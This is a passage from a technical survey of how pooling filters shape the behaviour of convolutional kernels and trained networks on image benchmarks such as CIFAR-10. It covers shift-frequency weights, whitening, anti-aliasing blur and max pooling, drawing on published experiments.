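On CIFAR-10, the best window improves accuracy by 13.6 points over no pooling, and shifts of up to four pixels account for 10.5 of those points. Global pooling scores 3.3 points below the best window. The best c was 12 or 16 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Fashion-MNIST, for every depth. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because the clothes are always centred, while objects in photographs can be almost anywhere. This fits a penalty on position-dependence, which should help a lot when position is mostly irrelevant and much less when it carries information. For one of their kernels, global pooling on Fashion-MNIST did slightly worse than no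 pooling (91.3% against 91.5%).

### Pooling as training on shifted copies

People who train networks on images usually add shifted copies of each image to the training data, a practice called data augmentation. Li and colleagues prove that, for deep convolutional kernels with global pooling, training on every shifted copy gives the same function as full invariance to shifts, just as it does for kernels that compare whole signals.

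Suppose that the unpooled kernel K gives the same score when both images shift together, and that we train it on all the shifted copies. Copies of the same image have the same label and play identical roles, so the regression gives them all the same coefficient a_m. The prediction for a new image y is then

Σ_m a_m Σ_t K(t·x_m, y),

where t runs over the shifts. The inner sum is the globally pooled kernel, up to a constant factor, so that kernel makes the same predictions from the original images alone. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 shifts, so the augmented dataset would have 51.2 million images, and its kernel matrix would be about a million times larger.

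The proof assumes that images wrap around at the edges, so a shift can split a car, leaving its front at the left edge and its back at the right. Li and colleagues therefore allow only small shifts, which keep the images realistic, and call the result local average pooling. Local average pooling is similar but not identical to training on slightly shifted copies. The proof requires the shifts to form a group, but two four-pixel shifts make an eight-pixel shift, which is outside the allowed set.

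Mirror images do form a group, since flipping twice restores the original. Adding them raised the 80.1% in the table to 81.3%.

### Kernels with little or no pooling

Bietti tested kernels with one to three layers and Gaussian filters, using kernel ridge regression with a penalty of 10^(−8). Computing the kernel matrix for the full training set took about ten hours on 1,000 processor cores, so he ran many comparisons on only 10,000 images.

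His one-layer kernel is the closest of these to the kernel in the theory. With patches of 6 × 6 pixels and 10,000 training images, accuracy rose with the pooling factor Δ and then levelled off:

| Pooling factor Δ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.6% | 73.3% | 75.5% | 75.8% | 75.5% |

The filter's width and the downsampling change together in the table, so it does not isolate the effect of either. But the optimum is broad, and at Δ = 8 the filter covers 17 positions, about half the width of the image. Li and colleagues also found that wide windows work best on CIFAR-10.

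Bietti also removed the filters from a two-layer kernel and kept only the strides, so each layer discards most positions. Accuracy on 10,000 images fell below 40%, whereas his two-layer kernels with Gaussian filters reached about 80%. On 1,000 images, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix decayed much more slowly without pooling, so the unpooled kernel has a larger effective dimension, as the theory predicts.

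The drop to 40% probably overstates what pooling contributes. If the kernel used 3 × 3 patches and strides of 2 and 5, as in his standard architecture, the second layer would use only three of every five rows and columns, or 36% of the remaining positions, so removing the filter would also discard information. The unpooled kernels of Li and colleagues discard nothing and reach about 66%, although they have more layers and five times as much training data.

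Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, compared kernels on far larger datasets, using artificial images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. An eight-layer kernel without pooling, trained on 5 million of these images, classified 83.4% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A ten-layer kernel with average pooling reached 89.1% with 1.6 million, and its error also fell at a faster rate as the training set grew. The faster rate need not come from pooling, because the two kernels also differ in depth and in how they combine patches. It therefore does not necessarily contradict the result of Favero and colleagues that pooling changes only the constant factor.

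### Gaussian filters against flat averages

The largest effect of filter choice in this literature comes from a swap that Bietti made in two kernels:

| Kernel | Pooling factors | Gaussian filters | Flat averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 2, 5 | 88.3% | 75.9% |
| Three layers | 2, 2, 2 | 88.2% | 72.4% |

Flat averages lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points, more than a fivefold reduction in training data did. With Gaussian filters, the same kernels still reached 81.1% and 80.7% when trained on 10,000 images instead of 50,000. A rough extrapolation from these two training-set sizes suggests that flat averages lower accuracy as much as cutting the data by a factor of about 11 for the two-layer kernel and 16 for the three-layer one.

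The experiment does not establish that the Gaussian's stronger penalty on high frequencies explains the result. Bietti gives the size of the Gaussian filters, 2Δ + 1 positions, but not the size of the averages that replaced them. For Δ = 2 there are two natural sizes, and the one-layer theory gives quite different predictions for them.

If the averages also covered five positions, the flat and Gaussian filters differed only in shape. For a shift-invariant target on 30 positions with α = 2, the effective dimension d_eff is about 9.8 for the flat window and 9.6 for a Gaussian with σ = √2 cut off at five positions. On an image, the weights for rows and columns multiply, so the flat window needs only about 4% more data.

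If the averages were Δ positions wide, as is common in neural networks, the filter would be narrower and neighbouring windows would not overlap. The effective dimension for a window of two is 19.1, twice as large, so on an image the kernel needs about four times as much data. The narrower window would then matter much more than its flat shape. In Bietti's one-layer results, narrowing the filter from Δ = 4 to Δ = 2 also lost almost six points.

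Neither calculation gives a factor as large as 11 or 16. Both describe a single layer without downsampling, whereas Bietti's kernels have two or three layers with downsampling. Aliasing from a poor filter therefore reaches the next layer, which combines the waves nonlinearly. This could amplify a small difference between filters, but nobody has measured by how much.

Bietti's explanation is that flat averages need deeper kernels. He cites the Myrtle kernels of Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, which use only 3 × 3 patches and non-overlapping 2 × 2 averages. The ten-layer version reaches 88.2%, the same as Bietti's three-layer kernel with Gaussian filters. The "Gaussian" in its name, "Myrtle10-Gaussian", refers to the patch kernel, not the pooling.

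So kernels with small flat averages can still reach high accuracy. Depth alone does not seem to explain this, because Bietti's three-layer kernel lost more accuracy from the swap than his two-layer one. The Myrtle kernels apply several convolutional layers between some of the averages, and some of these kernels apply several averages in a row. They also keep pooling until a single position remains, which takes five halvings for a 32-pixel image, whereas pooling factors of 2, 2 and 2 leave a 4 × 4 grid. Any of these differences could matter. A direct test would be to put Gaussian filters into a Myrtle kernel, but neither Bietti nor Shankar and colleagues report one.

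### What a single layer misses

The exact theory covers one-layer kernels, which perform well below the best kernels on photographs. Bietti fixed the architecture of a two-layer kernel, with 3 × 3 patches and pooling factors of 2 and 5, and changed only the second layer's patch kernel. Accuracy was 87.9% with an exponential patch kernel, 87.7% with a cubic one, 86.9% with a quadratic one and 80.9% with a linear one, which makes the whole kernel behave much like a one-layer kernel. Most of the second layer's benefit therefore comes from combining pairs of patches, the case that Bietti's two-layer theory describes.

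He found the same pattern on SVHN, a set of house-number digits from Google Street View with 73,257 training images. Accuracy was 89.5% with an exponential second layer, 88.6% with a quadratic one and 78.5% with a linear one. He used an approximation of the kernel that needs less computation. He also chose the penalty by its accuracy on the test set, so the figures are slightly optimistic. The comparison gives evidence about depth but not about pooling, which was the same throughout.

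*The Physics of Data and Tasks* also compares kernels on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as planes against cars. Deep hierarchical convolutional kernels did best on every pair tested, and shallow kernels, both convolutional and fully connected, did worst.

### Whitening matters about as much as the filter

Almost all of the best results depend on whitening the images first. ZCA whitening is a linear transformation that removes the correlations between pixels and gives them equal variance, while changing the image as little as possible.

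Shankar and colleagues whitened whole images. Without this step, their five-layer kernel's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.7%, while a trained network with the same architecture fell only from 89.8% to 87.8%. Bietti whitened small patches instead and averaged the overlapping results back into an image. When he switched his two-layer kernel to whole-image whitening, its accuracy dropped from 88.3% to about 80%.

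Li and colleagues got a similar gain from an older preprocessing method. They cut 2,048 random 5 × 5 patches out of the training images, normalised and whitened them, and used them as the filters of an extra first layer. With this step and mirrored copies of the images, the accuracy of their best kernel rose from about 82% to 88.9%, matching AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. That kernel describes a wide network in which only the last layer trains. The best neural tangent kernel reached 88.4%.

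Bietti suggests that whitening helps by reducing the effective dimension of the patches and aligning the kernel's strongest components with the labels. According to the theory, whitening may also help by removing some of the correlation between pixels, which brings photographs closer to the uniform signals that the theorems assume. Pooling saves less data when neighbouring patches are similar, and correlated pixels bias even an unpooled kernel towards low shift frequencies.

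Changing the whitening can move accuracy by eight points, so a difference of a few points between two papers can't safely be attributed to their pooling filters.

### How close kernels come to trained networks

Kernels with fixed features had reached 91.2% accuracy by 2023. Adlam and colleagues got this result with a tuned ten-layer Myrtle kernel, expanding the training set 20-fold with altered copies of the images. Their best kernel without pooling reached 81.3% with the same augmentation, and their fully connected kernel 64.1%.

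Shankar and colleagues also trained networks with the Myrtle architecture. With mirrored images as the only augmentation, the ten-layer kernel reached 89.8% accuracy and the network 93.4%. With random crops and blanked-out squares added, the network reached 96.0%. Its 4.0% error is less than half the 8.8% of the best fixed kernel, though the two results used different augmentation.

The kernel figures are also slightly inflated because Shankar and colleagues chose one setting to maximise accuracy on the test set, which gained about 0.3 points. According to a footnote in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), the kernel with Gaussian patch functions has no exact counterpart among finite-width networks, so the comparison with the trained network is only approximate.

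Trained networks do not always outperform these kernels. Bietti trained a network with the same architecture as his two-layer kernel, and its best accuracy was about 83%, compared with 87.9% for the kernel.

Later kernel records come from deep kernel machines, which adjust the representations in their intermediate layers to the data. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2023), in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines*, reached 92.7% in about 77 GPU hours. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (2024) raised the record to 94.5% with a new form of regularisation and faster, lower-precision arithmetic. This is level with an ordinary small trained network such as the community baseline AirBench94, which averages 94.0% over 25 runs in *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) when it combines predictions for several altered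 copies of each test image. But deep kernel machines do not have a fixed set of eigenvalues, so their accuracy is not evidence about the weights κ_j.

Most of this work uses small images because a pooled kernel compares every position in one image with every position in the other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of pixels. Adlam and colleagues calculate that images of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard size for trained networks, would need 2,401 times as much computation per comparison as CIFAR-10. The largest images they tried were 64 × 64 pixels, from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% accuracy on this dataset, similar to the 43.1% and 45.4% that others had reported for two networks trained without augmentation.

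### Why kernels do well on images at all

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier, with its neural tangent kernel on CIFAR-10. The two learning curves stayed close together up to about 10,000 examples. On artificial targets built from products of a few inputs, by contrast, trained fully connected networks beat kernels by orders of magnitude after about 1,000 examples.

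The proposed explanation is alignment, meaning that for image labels, most of the target lies in the components with the largest eigenvalues. In a test of this explanation, curves showing the cumulative share of the target in the top components correctly predicted the differences in error between the artificial tasks and CIFAR-10.

The alignment that Göring and colleagues describe has two sources. Image labels depend mostly on functions that vary slowly with pixel values, and the useful patterns are local, which suits the bias of deep convolutional kernels towards neighbouring pixels. Shift frequency is a separate property, and they do not measure how much of the CIFAR-10 target lies at each frequency j. Accuracy is better with moderate pooling, which suggests that most of the target lies at low j, but this evidence is indirect. A direct measurement would split the labels into their shift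 frequencies and compare each part's share with κ_j.

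## Do trained convolutional networks behave the same way?

The eigenvalues discussed so far are those of fixed kernels. A network's neural tangent kernel depends on its weights, so in a network of ordinary width the kernel changes during training, and its initial eigenvalues describe only the start of training.

Part of the theory still applies to trained networks that end with average pooling. If we freeze such a network at any point in training and fit a new linear output layer to its pooled features, we are doing regression with a fixed kernel. The last pooling layer therefore multiplies the kernel's eigenvalues by κ_j under the same conditions as in a deep convolutional kernel.

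Training can change the eigenvalues that pooling multiplies, though. Consider a filter with two weights, w_1 and w_2, that acts directly on ±1 pixels. It gives a wave of single pixels with shift frequency j the weight

|w_1 + w_2 e^(2πi·j/d)|².

If w_1 and w_2 are independent random numbers with mean zero, the average of this expression over many filters is the same for every j, so the unpooled kernel treats all shift frequencies equally. If training makes the two weights equal, the filter acts as a pooling window and favours low frequencies. If training makes them opposite, the filter favours high frequencies. A trained layer can therefore strengthen or counteract the bias of the pooling layer.

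### When a changing kernel helps

A kernel can change a lot without improving the predictions. Göring and colleagues measured how far the neural tangent kernel of a convolutional network moved during training on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. Their measure did not distinguish the two cases, although shuffled labels contain nothing to generalise from. In a fully connected network trained on an artificial task, the kernel moved more with true labels. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and left the test error almost unchanged.

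On images, finite networks sometimes beat their kernels, as the deep Myrtle networks do, and sometimes lose to them. Bietti's two-layer network reached about 83% accuracy, against 87.9% for the kernel. The network used ReLU units and the kernel used exponential patch functions, but this difference explains little of the gap. The neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network with the same architecture reached 87.2%. Bietti suggests that gradient descent may need more layers before it can exploit hierarchical structure in the data. More tuning might also have raised the 83%, since he was not looking for a good finite network.

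Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, offer a simplified model of what gradient descent adds. They start from very small weights and find that, early in training, each layer amplifies certain directions in the features it receives. Their method, Neural LoFi, replaces training with an explicit search for those directions. In a convolutional layer, let z_u(x) be the features at position u, s the number of positions and y the label, centred so that its average is zero. Each candidate direction v of length one gets the score

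average over images of y · (1/s) Σ_u ⟨v, z_u(x)⟩².

The method keeps the directions with the largest absolute scores, passes them through a random nonlinear layer, and repeats the search on the result. Each round builds a new kernel that depends on the labels, whereas kernel ridge regression uses one kernel chosen in advance.

The benefit can be large when the target has several levels. In one artificial task with d inputs, the label depends on about √d hidden quantities, each a quadratic function of the inputs. Neural LoFi needs on the order of d^2.5 examples, while a fixed kernel needs at least about d⁴ to do better than guessing. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 examples versus 100 million for d = 100.

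The score correlates the label with a squared response averaged over all positions, and on a circle that average has shift frequency 0. If the target is the alternating sum of the products x_ix_{i+1} on uniform signals, every direction in the first layer has an expected score of zero, so the method has no direction to amplify. The search is thus as biased towards invariance as global pooling. This bias comes from averaging over positions, so a real network with separate output weights for each position need not share it.

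Dandi and colleagues compared the method with gradient descent on CIFAR-10, with the classes merged into animals and vehicles. For convolutional networks, it matched or beat gradient descent when data were scarce or training was short, but gradient descent did better with more data and longer training. The method therefore seems to describe early feature learning reasonably well, but not a fully trained network. They also tested how well the learned features agree, but the version they describe in most detail used fully connected networks.

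In the first convolutional layer, Neural LoFi selected a colour-sensitive filter, then filters for edges and local contrast, some of which take differences between neighbouring pixels. These filters respond to fine detail, so the learned features do not favour low image frequencies. But the average of their squared responses over the whole image does not change when the image shifts.

### Trained filters that act as pooling

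Layers after the first often learn to pool. In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) examined the 3 × 3 filters of VGG11, an image classifier with eight convolutional layers. They split each filter into nine waves, from constant to rapidly alternating, and measured the strength of each before and after training. On CIFAR-10, the filters of layers 2 to 6 became mostly low-frequency, but those of layers 1, 7 and 8 did not. On ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, every layer except the first shifted towards low frequencies.

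A filter with nine equal weights is a flat 3 × 3 pooling window. If several such layers are stacked and the features are positive, the ReLU units between them have no effect, and the combined filter approaches a Gaussian. Training can therefore produce the kind of filter that worked best in Bietti's kernels. Tomasini and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Ruderman and colleagues, in which networks with and without pooling layers ended up similarly stable to deformations.

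Spatial pooling explains only part of the networks' stability. Tomasini and colleagues randomly rewired the channels between successive layers but left each filter intact, which would have made no difference if stability came only from spatial pooling. The rewired networks still gained some stability with depth, but were less stable than the originals. The rest of the original networks' stability comes from "channel pooling", which the theory of κ_j does not cover and in which a network combines filters that are, for example, rotated copies of one another.

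As networks became less sensitive to small deformations during training, they also became more sensitive to random pixel noise, because ReLU units make noise positive and pooling then adds it up instead of cancelling it. The ratio of the two sensitivities predicted test error better than either one alone.

Downsampling affects how fast sensitivity to deformations falls with A, the width of the region that feeds a unit. In a simple task where the label depends on the distance between two bright pixels, the average squared change after a small movement fell as 1/A² without strides, which matches the 4/ω² bound for a flat pooling window. With strides equal to the filter size, it fell only as 1/A. The regions then do not overlap, so a one-pixel movement matters only if the pixel crosses a boundary. This happens in about 1/A of cases and changes the output by a large amount.

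### Max pooling

Many networks use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. It has no frequency weights, because the maximum of a sum is generally not the sum of the maxima. For two positions with values a and b,

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

The first term is average pooling. The second applies a high-pass filter by taking the difference between neighbours, then takes the absolute value. A one-layer kernel with average pooling has nothing like the second term, because that term depends on two patches at once.

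*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 on a circle. Max pooling over two positions with a stride of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the signal is first shifted by one position, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1.

The Fourier transform explains the difference. Before downsampling, the maxima are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This list contains the fastest wave, which alternates at every position, and the original signal does not. Downsampling with a stride of two keeps only positions where that wave has the same value, so the wave becomes a constant. This constant adds 0.25 to the true mean of 0.75 on one sampling grid and subtracts 0.25 on the other. Average pooling with the same window and stride gives a mean of 0.5 on both grids, because it is a linear filter, which can weaken waves but cannot create new ones.

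Zhang keeps the maximum but blurs its output before downsampling. With weights (1, 2, 1)/4, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. They still differ, but their means now agree because this filter completely removes the highest frequency.

### Blurring before downsampling

The same change works for any layer with a stride. Since the blur is a linear filter over positions in the feature map, it is the closest counterpart in trained networks to the pooling filters of the kernel theory. Zhang compared a flat window of two positions with a triangular filter and longer binomial filters, whose weights come from Pascal's triangle. A binomial filter of m positions has relative frequency weight cos^(2(m−1))(πj/d). The table below gives results for VGG13 on CIFAR-10, and its third column shows this weight at j = d/4, the highest frequency that a stride of two can represent.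 Agreement is how often two randomly shifted copies of an image get the same label, and accuracy is also measured on shifted images. "Augmented" means that the network was trained on shifted copies.

| Filter before downsampling | Positions | κ_j/κ_0 at j = d/4 | Agreement | Accuracy | Agreement, augmented | Accuracy, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 87.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% |
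| flat | 2 | 0.5 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| triangular | 3 | 0.25 | 93.9% | 91.4% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| binomial | 5 | 0.06 | 96.3% | 92.6% | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| binomial | 7 | 0.016 | 98.1% | 93.0% | 98.8% | 93.2% |

Filters that penalise high frequencies more give more consistent labels, but the longer filters are also wider, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shape from that of width. Accuracy on shifted images rises by 5.6 points without augmentation but falls slightly with it, which fits the kernel result that pooling has much the same effect as training on shifted copies.

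On ImageNet, the five-position binomial filter raised the accuracy of the standard classifier ResNet-50 from 76.16% to 77.04% and its agreement from 89.20% to 91.31%. All three filters improved accuracy in all nine networks that Zhang tried, though in one case by only 0.03 points. Later work has qualified these 2019 figures.

Training does not find the best blur for consistency. When Zhang let training adjust the blur filters, accuracy held up, but consistency fell from 98.0% to 97.5% starting from the triangular filter and from 98.4% to 97.3% starting from the five-position binomial filter. He notes that the training objective does not directly reward shift invariance. The fixed blur did, however, lead the ordinary convolutional layers to learn smoother filters.

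### What later work found about aliasing

Azulay and Weiss retested the blurred networks in an updated version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) and found that blurring had a relatively small effect under their own protocols. The networks were stable on images like those in the training set, but on atypical images a one-pixel shift still changed the top prediction up to 20% of the time.

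One reason is that short blur filters let some high frequencies through. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) makes this point, proposes a pooling operation that commutes exactly with shifts, and proves that it is the best downsampling for reconstructing the original signal. Another reason is that nonlinear layers create new high frequencies, as max pooling does in the example. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) credits the image generator StyleGAN3 with showing that nonlinear operations cause aliasing, as do changes in resolution. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) compared three networks and found more high-frequency energy in deeper feature maps, and its method learns stronger blurs for deeper layers.

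Other methods achieve invariance without heavily penalising high frequencies. Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling computes every possible downsampling grid and keeps the one with the most energy. In Zhang's example the grids hold 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, so the method picks the second whether or not the input has shifted. Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, centre Gaussian-weighted functions on the maximum of the feature map. They report 100% agreement between shifted copies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of rotated digits. Their proof covers shifts that wrap around at the edges and assumes a unique maximum. Both methods choose positions from the data, so they are nonlinear and have no fixed κ_j.

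Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, analyse the linear part of a strided layer on circular signals. As in the downsampled kernels, a stride of Δ mixes waves whose frequencies differ by multiples of d/Δ. If the layer has several filters with transforms ŵ_m, the link between frequencies j and j′ is

(1/Δ) Σ_m ŵ_m(j) · ŵ_m(j′)*,

where the star again denotes the complex conjugate. For one pooling filter, the size of this link is √(κ_jκ_j′)/Δ, so the only way to remove it is to remove one of the two waves. With several filters, the terms can cancel.

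For example, a layer with a stride of two could use the filters (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Each filter alone causes aliasing, but the links it creates between frequencies cancel those of the other, and together the filters pass every frequency with equal strength. Haider and colleagues prove that a layer scales the size of every signal by the same factor exactly when its total response is flat and all the links vanish. They use this result to design training objectives that suppress aliasing with little computation. A trained layer can therefore avoid aliasing in this sense without a bias towards low frequencies.

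This kind of stability differs from stability to shifts. With the two filters above, the signal 0, 0, 1, 1 repeated around the circle gives zero for every difference, but shifting it by one position makes every difference nonzero. The output keeps the same size but changes a lot.

### Frequencies in images and in weights

Several well-known studies of "high frequency" in trained networks concern detail in the input image. In *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, Wang et al. (2020) split CIFAR-10 test images into a low-frequency part, which looks like the original, and a high-frequency part, which looks mostly black. For about 600 images, ResNet-18 gave the high-frequency part the same label as the original image and the low-frequency part a different one. Wang et al. argue that fine detail happens to correlate with the labels and that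 nothing in training discourages its use, but they do not claim that networks prefer it.

Wang's results are compatible with a strong pooling penalty, because a function can use fine detail and still have shift frequency 0. They therefore cannot show whether pooling penalises high shift frequencies. Testing that would require comparing networks that differ only in their pooling and measuring how their outputs vary when the input shifts.

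Wang also reports that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors) have smoother filters. Smoothing the filters of an ordinary network made it only marginally more robust. So smooth filters are more a result of robustness than a cause of it, and it would be risky to infer from them what pooling does.

Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, and measured the frequency content of the weights. The high-frequency energy of the 3 × 3 filters grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay and about 2.4 times with it. Weight decay also raised accuracy from 92.03% to 94.46%. Lu concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter.

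The measure compares high-frequency energy only with its own starting value, so it does not establish that weight decay suppresses high frequencies more than low ones. Weight decay shrinks all weights, and the measure would improve even if every frequency shrank by the same factor. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, limited the growth in high-frequency energy almost as well (to about 2.6 times its starting value), but accuracy fell to 91.65%. Lower high-frequency energy alone therefore does not explain the gain in accuracy.

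Whether weight frequency is informative about pooling depends on the layer. First-layer filters, whose weights Lu plots during training, act on pixels, so their frequency is image frequency. Later filters act on feature maps, and a smooth filter there averages features over neighbouring positions, as a pooling window does. The measurements of Tomasini and colleagues are more informative about pooling because they separate the layers and include the low frequencies.
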